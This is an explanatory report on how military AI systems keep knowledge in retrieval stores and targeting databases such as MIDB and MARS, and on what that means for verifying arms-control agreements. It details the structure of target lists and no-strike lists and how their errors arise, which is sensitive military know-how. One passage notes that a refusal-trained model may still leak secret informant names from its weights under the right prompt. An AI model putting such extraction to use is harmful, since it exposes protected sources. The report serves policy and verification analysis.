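# Classified and targeting databases as the place where military AI keeps its knowledge, and what this means for verification

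## How does a language model answer from documents it was never trained on?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use such models to summarise reports, answer analysts' questions and help choose targets. In many of these systems, the model is a commercial product, much the same one that a law firm or a student might use. The secret material is stored separately, in databases and document collections that software searches while the model works on an answer. This matters for any international agreement on military AI, because an inspector who examines only the model may find nothing unusual if the dangerous knowledge is in the databases.

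### Weights and input

Apart from a little randomness, a language model's weights and input determine what it writes. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. They normally stay fixed afterwards. The input is all the text that the surrounding software supplies for a particular answer: the user's question, the operator's instructions and any documents the software adds. The model can therefore use facts it learned from its training text as well as facts that appear only in its input, such as those in a report filed that morning.

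Putting a document in a model's input does not change the model's weights. Microsoft relied on this in May 2024, when it put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the internet for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the model was static, meaning it could read files but not learn from them. Microsoft's William Chappell explained that nobody wanted the model to learn from an analyst's questions and later reveal something from them.

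Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen documents, changes the weights. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, a US Air Force research question with a short reading list, names fine-tuning and retrieval as techniques for working with the service's scattered datasets. In a paper on that list, Captain Jonathan Nicholson argues for retrieval because knowledge in the weights is static and retraining is slow and costly.

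### Retrieval, step by step

Retrieval means finding records in a document store (any collection outside the model that it can search or query) and placing them in the model's input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the whole design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A separate neural network, the encoder, turned each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and the software stored the vectors in an index. A matching encoder turned each question into a vector too. The software then picked the passages whose vectors were closest to the question's, typically five or ten, and joined their text to the question before the model wrote its answer.

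One version of their system puts the division of labour into a formula. For a question x, an answer y and retrieved passages z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the k closest passages.

The first factor measures how well a passage fits the question. The second is the probability that the model, given both question and passage, writes that answer. The passage z comes from the store, and the model's weights determine how it affects the answer.

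A simple example with two-number vectors shows how the search works. Suppose the first number records how much a text concerns ships and the second how much it concerns the Persian Gulf. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and no single number has such a clear meaning. An analyst asks which warships are in the Gulf, and the encoder turns the question into (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the store holds three reports. To compare each report with the question, the software multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together, and adds the two products.

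| Invented report | Vector | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: log of a naval patrol in the Gulf | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| B: repair schedule at a distant dockyard | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| C: weather summary for the Gulf | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

All these vectors have length one, so a similarity of 1 would mean that two of them point in the same direction. If the system keeps the two reports most similar to the question, A and B go into the input. B doesn't help answer the question, but the search measures only similarity, and B is more similar to the question than C is.

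The model then receives the retrieved passages as ordinary text. *Talk to the NDAA* (Garrison, Fisher and Berge, 2024) describes a system of this kind, built at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, to answer questions about a draft of the annual defence bill. The software pasted two to seven passages under a heading, then added the instruction "Given the context information and not prior knowledge, answer the query" and the question. That instruction doesn't prevent the model from using knowledge stored in its weights. On one standard test, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

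They also tested whether the model's facts came from the index by swapping the index without retraining the model. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked the model who held them, using a Wikipedia index from each date. It named about 70% of the leaders correctly when the index matched the year, but only 12% with one mismatched pairing and 4% with the other.

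### Who may see which record

Intelligence agencies share secrets on a need-to-know basis, so a store that answered every user from all its records would reveal secrets to people not cleared to see them. To prevent this, the software can check the user's access rights before a record reaches the model. Suppose the analyst in the toy case has no clearance for report A. If the software removes A before searching for the best two reports, it finds B and C. If it searches first, it finds A and B, then removes A and leaves the model with only B.

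Report A stays out of the input either way, but the order of searching and filtering affects security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as the easiest method to build and the weakest, because the store has already released the forbidden record and only one filter keeps it from the model. Labelling every passage with access rights and filtering during the search is better, but a policy change then means updating every passage. A separate store for each group of users gives the best isolation but duplicates a lot of data. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) also finds late checks far riskier than early ones.

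A model's weights can't be filtered by user in this way. Once fine-tuning has mixed a thousand documents into one set of numbers, nobody can switch off the forty that a given user may not see. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft conclude in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) that a fine-tuned model should go only to people with permission to read every document used in the fine-tuning. This gives agencies a reason beyond cost and convenience to keep secrets in document stores rather than in weights. A small cell of analysts with identical clearances could still have its own model. The researchers also describe how to find groups of users and documents in which every user may read every document, and Microsoft sells a fine-tuning product that works this way.

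### Counting warships

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, Fortune, April 2026) gives a hypothetical example. An Iraq analyst preparing a report on US Navy assets in the Persian Gulf asks an AI assistant for the latest count of warships. The system searches a secure library of recent classified reports on deployments. It passes the relevant details to a commercial model, such as Google's Gemini, which runs on secure servers and writes the reply. The assistant could not answer a question about secret Chinese technology, because neither the analyst's library nor the model's training data contains documents on it.

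German distinguishes what a model "knows" from what it looks up. In this case the weights supply English, the idea of a warship, the location of the Gulf and the ability to turn a terse report into a readable sentence. The number of ships there this week comes from the library. Without the library, the model can still write fluently about the Navy, perhaps with a stale figure from its training text, but it cannot get the current count.

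German's library is a vector database, searched by resemblance as in the toy case. This works well if a recent report states the total number of ships. But if forty reports each give the location of one ship, a search that returns the ten closest passages will miss most of the fleet.

### When the model queries a database

Experiments in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) support this. The researchers generated 350 fictional hotel pages and asked questions that needed facts from many pages at once. Vector search followed by a strong reasoning model got 33% right. When they first turned the pages into a database table and had a model query it, accuracy rose to 90% with columns designed by people and 52% with columns chosen by a model. On another set of documents, the vector search method gave the wrong answer to a question about average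 goals per football World Cup because the search retrieved only 13 of the 22 tournaments, although the model averaged those 13 correctly.

Retrieving more passages helps only up to a point. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for any fixed vector length, there are collections in which no question can return certain combinations of documents as the top results. The proof covers systems that give each text a single vector, the most common type.

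The database route works differently. The software gives the model the question and a description of the available tables. The model then writes a query, often in SQL, the standard language for databases. For the warships it might look like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ships
WHERE type = 'warship'
  AND region = 'Persian Gulf'
  AND status = 'deployed';
```

The database software checks every row, counts the matches and returns one number, which goes into the model's input. The model has to pick the right table, columns and conditions, but it never has to handle the rows. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that recent systems break this task into parts and use the result of running a query to correct the query.

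Palantir, the company whose software underlies the US military's Maven Smart System, documents both routes for its commercial customers. Palantir's *Retrieval context* describes a search that passes the most relevant objects or passages to the model with each message. Palantir's *Tools* describes an "object query" that lets a model filter records, total them and follow links between them, and it marks an older vector-search tool as legacy. In the worked example in *AIP Analyst*, a coffee chain wants to know which rival shops lie within 10 km of Northampton, and the system finds the shop records and applies a map filter. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven gets its language models through the same Palantir AI platform, but public manuals can't show how the military has set it up.

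For target records, this second route matters more than text search. A planner who wants every air-defence radar within 50 km of a flight path needs the complete list, with coordinates and the date when someone last checked each entry. The ten passages that most resemble the question are a poor substitute. A database can apply exact conditions on place, type and date, which similarity search handles badly because an encoder may represent an outdated record of a site and its correction almost identically.

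Plain text can also support exact work, with more effort. *ScalableRAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) had a model search raw documents in several steps and save each complete set of matches for later counting. On 50 of the hotel pages it scored 72%, against 32% for a multi-step searcher that didn't save such sets. So a state that has only written reports, and no structured database, may still be able to get exact answers from them.

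### The argument about inspection

Verification means the ways in which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In arms control this usually involves declarations by each state about what it holds, and inspectors or sensors that compare the declarations with what is actually there. Certainty is rarely on offer. Governments ask instead whether they would catch a violation big enough to matter while they still had time to respond. They also worry about what inspectors might learn along the way, since opening a site can expose secrets that the agreement doesn't cover. With military AI, inspectors might look at the weights, at the computers that run the model or at the records it searches. A short argument says that looking at the weights is a waste of time:

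1. The facts that decide military outcomes, such as where enemy units are and which buildings are targets, sit in document stores and not in model weights.
2. Civilian and military users run models with the same weights.
3. States will not show their document stores to inspectors.
4. So an inspection that examines models misses what matters.

The first three premises are empirical, and any of them could be false, or true only in some countries. Premise 1 describes an engineering choice. The access problem gives agencies a good reason to make that choice, but German also mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data. Premise 2 depends on what armed forces buy and what they do with it afterwards. In *AIP security and privacy*, Palantir promises that customers' data will not be used to retrain the outside companies' models, but in the same answer it offers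 to help customers retrain their own private models. A privately retrained model would no longer have the same weights as the commercial one. Premise 3 is a forecast about governments that can be tested against the history of arms control. It also fails to separate handing over a database from letting inspectors check some limited fact about it, and a state might refuse the first but allow the second.

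Reaching the conclusion requires a judgment about what matters, which no experiment can supply. If an agreement barred language models from proposing targets at all, inspectors would care what the model was connected to and what it did there, regardless of the records' quality.

### Facts and skill

The argument also makes no distinction between knowing facts and having the skill to use them. A database can supply a radar's coordinates to any model. But working out from a dozen conflicting reports that the radar has probably moved, or writing a query that finds every radar of its type, takes skill that depends heavily on the model's weights.

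Garrison and colleagues saw this in a small test that gave GPT-4 and Mistral-7b, a much smaller model, the same bill and the same eight questions under many settings. GPT-4's answers were graded relevant 73% of the time and Mistral's 45%, but Mistral did better at sticking to the retrieved text, with 89% against 77%. GPT-4 itself graded the answers, so the exact figures are somewhat suspect.

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test on business databases, with 1,066 questions drawn from logs of what business users had asked. Most of them can't be answered without a company's private rules, such as how it defines revenue. With only the question and a description of the tables, the best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote a correct query 6.8% of the time. Adding the company's documents raised that to 15.9%, and adding short extracts with the key rules raised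 it to 21.4%. On a sample of 212 questions, the extracts raised human experts' score from 33.5% to 84.0%, but Claude Code's only from 6.1% to 20.3%. The models date from early 2026, so the scores are probably out of date, but the gap shows that a system can be given the relevant facts and still often fail to use them.

Not all of a model's skill has to come from its weights, however. Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro files prepared in advance that explained in ordinary business terms what each column meant and how the tables joined. With these files and a program that turned simple requests into SQL, it answered 515 of 547 questions (94%) correctly on a different, well-known benchmark. Other published systems without such files scored between 2% and 31%, but they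 used older models, so the files can't explain the whole difference. Kim and colleagues also report that improving the files directly improves accuracy on the database they describe. An armed force that wrote good guides to its own target records could therefore make an unmodified commercial model much more capable, and the improvement would be stored alongside the records.

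## What is in the databases that military targeting draws on?

The US armed forces kept target records in databases long before they had language models to search them. American manuals, auditors and officials have described these databases in some detail, but not their secret entries. The main one is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's agency for intelligence on foreign armed forces.

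In a student guide from about 2014, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff call the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) the authoritative store of military and targeting intelligence worldwide. It covers installations, military units, command structures, equipment and population concentrations. It also holds all US target lists and no-strike lists. MIDB is a relational database, a set of tables whose rows refer to one another, so a user can ask for every facility of one type in a country, or for the amount of equipment each unit keeps at each site. One standard printout lists facilities with their vulnerabilities.

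### Units, places and reports

An order of battle lists an armed force's units, their command structure, and each unit's strength, location and equipment. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found that MIDB could track this information only statically. An analyst could record where a brigade was based but couldn't follow its movements.

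A facility record describes a place, such as an airfield, a radar site, a power station or a school. It has a category code for the place's function and an identifier called a basic encyclopedia (BE) number. Names are a poor way to identify places, since two reports may spell the same name differently or use it for different sites. Many targets that forces find during combat have no BE number yet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in the student guide that commanders can lose track of which targets they are striking if each part of a force makes up its own numbers for these targets.

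A large base may contain several facilities that share a BE number, and a suffix tells them apart. Here is an invented case, with simplified numbers, of a clinic and an ammunition store on one base:

| Field | Clinic | Ammunition store |
|---|---|---|
| BE number | 1001 | 1001 |
| Suffix | A | B |
| Category code | 43420 (medical clinics) | a code for ammunition storage |
| Name | North Base Clinic | North Base Magazine |
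| Coordinates | centre of the clinic | centre of the store |
| Source of coordinates | stereo satellite images | stereo satellite images |
| List | no-strike list | target list |

A query for everything numbered 1001 returns both buildings if it ignores the suffix, so the person or language model writing the query has to take this into account.

These records are based on intelligence reports. A typical report is a page of text or a marked-up image describing what a source saw or heard at a particular time. Agencies such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, supply much of this material. Analysts compare the reports and enter their conclusion in the database, so the reports contain more detail than the record and may contradict it.

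### Target lists and no-strike lists

Regional headquarters, which the US military calls combatant commands, maintain the target lists for their parts of the world. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) also makes the commands responsible for a folder of supporting material on each target. A separate restricted list covers lawful targets that forces may attack only in certain ways. Each restricted entry gives the limit, the reason for it and the person who can approve a strike. One permitted reason is that a strike would cause a loss of intelligence. For example, the US may gain more from intercepting a headquarters' calls than from destroying it, and an adversary who read that entry could guess that the calls were being intercepted.

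The no-strike list covers places that the law of war or US policy protects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides them into two categories. The more sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. The other covers homes, hotels, markets, stadiums, most power stations and food stores. The trade newspaper Defense Daily describes the next version of the instruction as classified, so current practice may differ from the 2015 version described here.

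To start a no-strike list, analysts query MIDB for a set of protected category codes, and the command then adds or removes entries. If an analyst has coded a school as a barracks, the query will not find it, and it stays off the list unless someone adds it by hand. The instruction lists the errors DIA should look for: wrong category codes, inaccurate coordinates for city centres, several numbers for one place, and numbers attached to the wrong names.

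The rules for changing a site's status also allow mistakes to last. If fighters store weapons in a school, analysts keep the school record and add a second record with a military code. Before a planned strike, the command must move the site from the no-strike list to a target list. If nothing suggests after 12 months that the school has resumed teaching, the command should work with analysts to delete the school record, leaving only the military one. The instruction recommends periodic reviews after that, but if pupils return and nobody notices, the database will still list the site only as a military target. A later section considers whether an outdated record played a part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

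### Who writes the records and who reads them

DIA supervises MIDB, but the commands and the armed services maintain their own portions. In the part that holds finished intelligence, only accounts with a special code for a record's subject can create, change or delete that record. Other analysts can propose a new record or a correction, which goes to the responsible office for approval. Proposals for no-strike entries may come from outside the intelligence agencies, from diplomats or coalition partners. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to expect some by fax, phone and email.

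MIDB is copied continuously between hundreds of nodes on networks with different levels of secrecy, so it isn't held in any single place. The student guide lists the whole US defence community, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as users, so a fair number of foreign officials already see at least some of its contents. But these officials work for close allies, and their access is little evidence of what the US would show a rival.

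MIDB does not contain all targeting information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in the 2016 standards that DIA's counterterrorism centre gave terrorism-related targets their own identification numbers and did not enter those numbers, or the information attached to them, into MIDB. Even an inspector with full access to MIDB would have missed this information.

### How old is MIDB?

Published ages for MIDB differ by a decade or more. GAO wrote in 2020 that it was over 20 years old. Kathy Bukolt, who runs the programme to replace it, said it was designed in the 1990s in an undated interview for SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space*. Defense Daily's undated *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* gives its age as more than 30 years, which also fits the 1990s if the article is from about 2025. Breaking Defense (2023) instead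 calls it a 1980s-era database.

As its name suggests, MIDB grew out of an earlier "integrated database" of facilities, equipment and orders of battle. It also absorbed several other systems, including a missile-tracking system and a space database. The 1980s date probably refers to the earlier integrated database or to some of the data, so it is safest to describe MIDB as a 1990s system with older contents.

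Its age shows mainly in how people use it. Analysts update it by hand. Bukolt compared it to a spreadsheet, and OODA Loop, a website on security and technology, describes analysts struggling to type in what new sensors deliver almost instantly. GAO added that MIDB had too little capacity for everything that forces needed, and contained nothing in areas such as cyberspace and space. (The absorbed space database makes the last point puzzling. Perhaps it held too little, or the wrong things, to meet the need.)

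### The replacement and the GAO review

DIA began work in 2018 on the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS. It planned for the software to take in reports, images and signals automatically, add publicly available information, and track forces as they move. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then DIA's director, said in remarks carried by ExecutiveGov (2023) that MARS takes everything in MIDB and adds modern tools, so that users get more than a satellite image and a description.

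GAO examined the programme between October 2019 and November 2020. Its auditors read DIA's plans and risk documents, interviewed intelligence officials and staff from nine of the 11 combatant commands, attended a MARS meeting and watched a demonstration of the first module, which covers infrastructure. Pandemic restrictions kept them from analysing the classified data on cost and schedule. They audited DIA's management of the project and did not check whether records in MIDB were correct.

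GAO's main finding was that DIA had no full plan for involving the people who would use the system, although it had held 12 workshops and drawn more than 900 software requirements from them. Six of the nine commands were satisfied with their contact with DIA and three were not. Many users couldn't tell whether their comments had changed anything. GAO recommended a detailed plan and closed the recommendation as implemented after DIA issued one in June 2021.

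The risks that the auditors recorded matter more here. Under MIDB's rules, only certain offices could update records on a given subject. DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add to MARS or change it, and GAO could not see how DIA would check all those entries in time. The technology for automatic data entry was immature, and DIA might find it hard to validate the algorithms in a way analysts could follow. Hundreds of other systems drew on MIDB and would eventually have to connect to MARS. An early estimate was that modernising just three targeting systems to use all of MARS's features would cost $155 million.

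In 2023 Berrier expected MARS to be fully working in 2025. By October 2024 the date had slipped to 2026, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024). Until then MARS had been available only at certain locations, and DIA was about to put it on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information. Officials also said MARS would be the first DIA system to control access down to individual people and devices. They hoped eventually to keep the data in one place and manage who sees what, instead of running copies on separate networks.

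Bukolt later said that MARS had reached its first operational stage, with the order-of-battle module in use, and that DIA would retire MIDB once MARS was complete. Defense Daily reported early 2026 as the target date. These forecasts predate the deadline, so they don't establish that the switch has happened. Anyone assessing US target data in late 2026 should allow for both systems being in use.

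### Why these records matter, and why they age

Target records are valuable partly because they are specific. A satellite-guided bomb goes to the coordinates its crew enters, even if they are wrong, so planners need an exact point and an estimate of its possible error. The US military states this error at 90% certainty, so a horizontal figure of 10 metres means a 90% chance that the true point lies within 10 metres of the recorded one. Measuring points this precisely takes a lot of skilled labour. A commercial model may well have learned from its training text that a country has an airbase near a certain town, but that does not replace measured coordinates for the base's fuel pumps.

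The records also go out of date at very different speeds. A dam stays in place for decades, but a mobile missile launcher may move within the hour, and a building can change its function without looking any different from above. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in 2015 that images used to estimate civilian harm before a strike should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a commander's waiver if nothing suggested a change nearby. They added in a footnote that this was not a standard for refreshing the database. A planner could therefore have a recent image and an old record of the same building, and the image might not show that the record was wrong.

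Each record also depends on its sources. Bukolt described a case in which analysts noticed that information about two facilities didn't match and traced the problem to a faulty source, whose error had spread to hundreds of records. With MARS, they corrected the records 21 hours faster than they could have with MIDB. She didn't know how long the error had been there. One success story from the head of the programme can't show how common such errors are, but it does show why analysts need to know where a fact came from, since a record without its sources is hard to correct when one of them turns out to be bad.

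Finally, many records lose value if the other side learns what is in them. A state that finds out its enemy has located a hidden launcher can move the launcher, and may also work out which satellite, intercepted call or informer gave the position away. Secrecy matters less for a large airbase, which anyone can find on a commercial satellite image. It matters most for things that move or hide, for weak points, and for gaps in the database, because an enemy would benefit from knowing which of its sites are missing.

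This evidence only partly supports the claim that databases hold the decisive facts. Under the 2015 instruction, forces could attack a site that wasn't yet on a target list if intelligence confirmed its military use and time was short, or if troops were taking fire from it. In those cases the deciding information comes from a drone's camera or a soldier on the radio, and the database may be updated afterwards.

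### A state's own forces

The databases described so far hold intelligence about other countries. Armed forces keep separate records about themselves. When the student guide was written, the US system for planning air operations drew on MIDB for target data and the enemy's order of battle, and on a separate air operations database for friendly units and bases, stocks at each base, standard weapon loads and airspace. In German's example, the analyst is counting US warships in the Persian Gulf, which is own-force data and would not come from MIDB.

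States keep data about their own forces and intelligence about others secret for different reasons. Data about a state's own forces shows what it has and where. That can be extremely sensitive in wartime, but rivals can observe much of it anyway, and states have at times exchanged some of it under treaties. Intelligence about others shows what a state knows, how it found out and what it has missed. In an agreement between rivals, the inspectors would probably come from the country whose bases and units those intelligence records describe. A government might therefore agree to declare its own brigades but refuse to show the inspectors its file on their country's brigades.

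No-strike lists fit neither description well. They are intelligence about other countries, yet most entries are hospitals, schools and mosques that local people can identify. Under the 2015 instruction, commands were to share the lists widely with coalition units that had no access to MIDB, by email or web posting where necessary. An adversary could misuse a complete list, for example by hiding weapons in the listed places. Even so, these lists look like the part of MIDB that a government could most easily discuss with outsiders.

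### NATO, Israel and China

Much less detail is available about other countries' databases. NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) includes a US objection to a passage about sharing target intelligence. The US rejected the suggestion that it was the only member to share such intelligence, and it objected to wording about extracts from MIDB because it thought the wording undermined efforts to improve data exchange. So allies seem to share target data in both directions. The objection doesn't show whether NATO keeps a common database or what one would contain.

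In April 2024, Israel's military told the Guardian that Lavender, a system then in the news for its role in Gaza, was a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It denied that Lavender was a list of people approved for attack. The statement places at least some Israeli targeting knowledge in a database, but it was a government's response to critical press reports and isn't supported by lists of fields and codes like the American ones.

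China very likely has a counterpart to MIDB, because a country with large numbers of long-range missiles needs coordinates for the bases it might fire them at and has to store them somewhere. This is an inference, and it doesn't show how any such database is organised, how often analysts update it or whether language models can search it.

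## Could the model's weights hold the same knowledge?

A large target database would probably fit in the weights of a modern language model. Keeping it there would be harder, because weights are slow to update and unreliable for exact figures, and nobody can hide part of them from someone who lacks clearance. These problems support the first premise of the inspection argument, that the decisive facts are in document stores. But since 2024 researchers have found several ways around them, and some work well enough that the premise may not hold for every future system.

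### Swapping the index

In the index-swap test by Lewis and colleagues, only the index changed and the weights stayed the same. Set out by year, the system named these shares of the leaders correctly:

| | Leaders in 2016 | Leaders in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Index from December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Index from December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

For the 2018 leaders, changing the index raised accuracy from 4% to 68%, so almost all of the system's usable knowledge about who held these offices must have been in the index. The 12% may be higher than the 4% because the 2018 Wikipedia still mentioned many people who had recently left office, while the 2016 version could not contain information about who would replace them.

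This doesn't rule out storing such facts in weights, because Lewis and colleagues had trained the model to work with retrieved passages. Other results in their paper show how much weights can hold. A version of the model with no access to documents completed the title *The Sun Also Rises* when given Hemingway's name and the words "The Sun". On a standard set of questions, a model with 11 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and no document store gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time. The retrieval system scored 44.5%, even though the model that wrote its answers had only 400 million parameters. So a designer can, to some extent, choose between storing facts in a large model's weights and using a small model that retrieves them from documents.

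### How much text fits?

Suppose a database has a million records of 1,000 characters each. Plain English text takes 8 bits per character, so the whole database takes at most

1,000,000 × 1,000 × 8 = 8 billion bits,

or one gigabyte. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people and worked out from the models' accuracy how much they must have stored. They found about 2 bits per parameter, which would put the database in 4 billion parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much a trained model helped to compress them. Their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter brings the requirement down to 2.2 billion. DeepSeek v4 Flash, the Chinese model that Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) used in *Internalizer*,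 has 284 billion parameters, so the database would need about 1% of its capacity.

These figures come from favourable conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li got 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Mixing in seven parts useless text to one part useful text cut capacity for the useful facts by a further factor of 20, although labelling the useful text with its source reduced that loss to a factor of two. Morris and colleagues' tabulated random-string results come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters. In a similar experiment with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter.

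| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 8 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 2.2 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 4 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 8 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 10 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures, mostly useless text | 0.05 | 160 billion |

Even the last row is smaller than DeepSeek v4 Flash. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less encouraging estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, but that public database has over 100 million entries.

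The 8 billion bits are also an upper limit, since most of the text in a record is predictable. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies runs to about 330 characters, or 2,600 bits, but apart from the name it contains only about 48 bits of information, such as a birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities and a university from 300. A target record would compress in the same way, except for its coordinates. Specifying one square metre on the Earth's surface takes about 49 bits, roughly as much as the whole biography without the name, and the rest of the record doesn't help predict them.

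### Where a database does better

An analyst who learns that a launcher has moved changes one row in the database, and the next query returns the new position. Making the same correction in a model's weights means retraining the model on enough text to replace the old position with the new one, then checking that nothing else has changed. This probably rules out weights as the main record for mobile forces, though it hardly matters for a fixed target such as a dam.

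Language models also have difficulty with exact recall. They build answers from likely pieces of text, and a coordinate with one wrong digit looks as plausible as the right one. A database returns the digits that someone entered, and a mapping program can use them without passing them through a language model.

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) adds that knowledge in weights is difficult to trace to its source. The DIA analysts who traced hundreds of errors to one faulty source could correct them because the records were separate and had identifiable sources. If a model had been trained on the same reports, analysts could test it with questions, but they couldn't list every fact the bad source had affected.

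They also could not reliably remove those facts from the model's weights. Researchers have proposed many methods for making a model "unlearn" something. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reviews these methods and describes them as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and difficult to evaluate. A database administrator, by contrast, can delete a row, though backups and copies may survive.

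According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), retrieval helps most when a task depends on precise facts, when the facts change quickly, when users need citations, or when one official source has to prevail. All four conditions apply to target records.

### The compartment argument

Nobody can filter weights by user, so a model trained on enough secrets to do its job will hold more than some of its users should see. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who now studies defence technology at CSIS, described this problem for intelligence agencies to German as "kind of a Catch-22".

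Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gave the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not see reports from covert sources about Chinese military technology. If one model had learned from reports on both subjects, that analyst could ask it for the real names of the agency's informants in an Asian country. The agency could train the model to refuse, but the names would still be in the weights, and the right prompt might bring them out.

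Raymond runs Unstructured, a company that prepares files for secure document libraries, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. But his argument matches what Microsoft's researchers concluded about companies, with the same exception for small groups whose members are all allowed to read the same files. It covers who can safely use a trained model, but not how well the training works.

### Fine-tuning against retrieval

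Several experiments have compared the two methods. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after their models' training data ended. They checked the questions by hand and kept 910. They either trained the models further on Wikipedia articles about the events or let the models retrieve passages from those articles.

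Further training raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 48% to 50%. Adding ten paraphrases of each passage raised it to 59%, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a fact has to appear many times in training for a model to learn it. Retrieval without further training raised the score to 88%, while the two further-trained versions scored 81% and 83% with retrieval.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They used events from 2024 and more than 10,000 questions, each of which required combining several facts.

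| Test | Model | No help | Further training on articles | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, 2023 events | Mistral 7B | 48% | 50% (59% with paraphrases) | 88% |
| Ovadia and colleagues, 2023 events | Llama 2 7B | 35% | 22% (39% with paraphrases) | 59% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 events | Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 65% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 events | Llama 2 7B | 28% | 33% | 67% |

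But Yang and colleagues also trained the models on questions and answers, rather than articles, about the same events, then tested them on other questions. Mistral scored 81% and Llama 2 scored 83%, well above the scores with retrieval.

This is a counterexample, though it's hard to say how much of the gain was knowledge. Two language models each wrote questions about the same passages, and the researchers used one set for training and the other for testing. The training therefore covered the relevant events in different words, which is a legitimate way to teach facts. It also gave the trained models practice at answering multiple-choice questions, and Yang and colleagues warn that this sort of training can mix up the effects of knowledge and practice. On general science questions, the same method raised Mistral's score from about 35% to 80%, so practice with the format probably explains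 a good part of the improvement.

Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on other facts. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first asked a Google model thousands of questions to find out which it could already answer. They then trained it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. When every fact in the training set was new, accuracy on the other questions was 37.5% if training stopped at the best moment and 25.8% if it continued until the model had learned the whole set.

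In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) trained three open models on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles connected with 100 people and places. After each pass through the articles, they asked the models ten questions about each person or place. The models learned facts on one pass and lost them on the next. One small model, trained for 100 passes on the main articles, did best between the third and fifth passes and then got much worse. Performance on unrelated tasks also began to fall on the first pass, unless the researchers restrained the training so tightly that the model learned almost nothing.

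Retrieval's advantage over training depended heavily on how often the original training data had mentioned a subject. With Llama 3.1 8B, the best version from any training pass improved recall by 3 percentage points for both well-known and obscure subjects. Retrieval from the full collection improved it by 3 points for well-known subjects and 11 for obscure ones, or 26 if the researchers supplied the right article. Most entries in a target database are more like the obscure subjects, since few people have written about a particular fuel pump or radar site. But OLMo, another of the models, reached the researchers' pass mark on 33 of the 100 subjects after training and only 25 with retrieval from the full collection.

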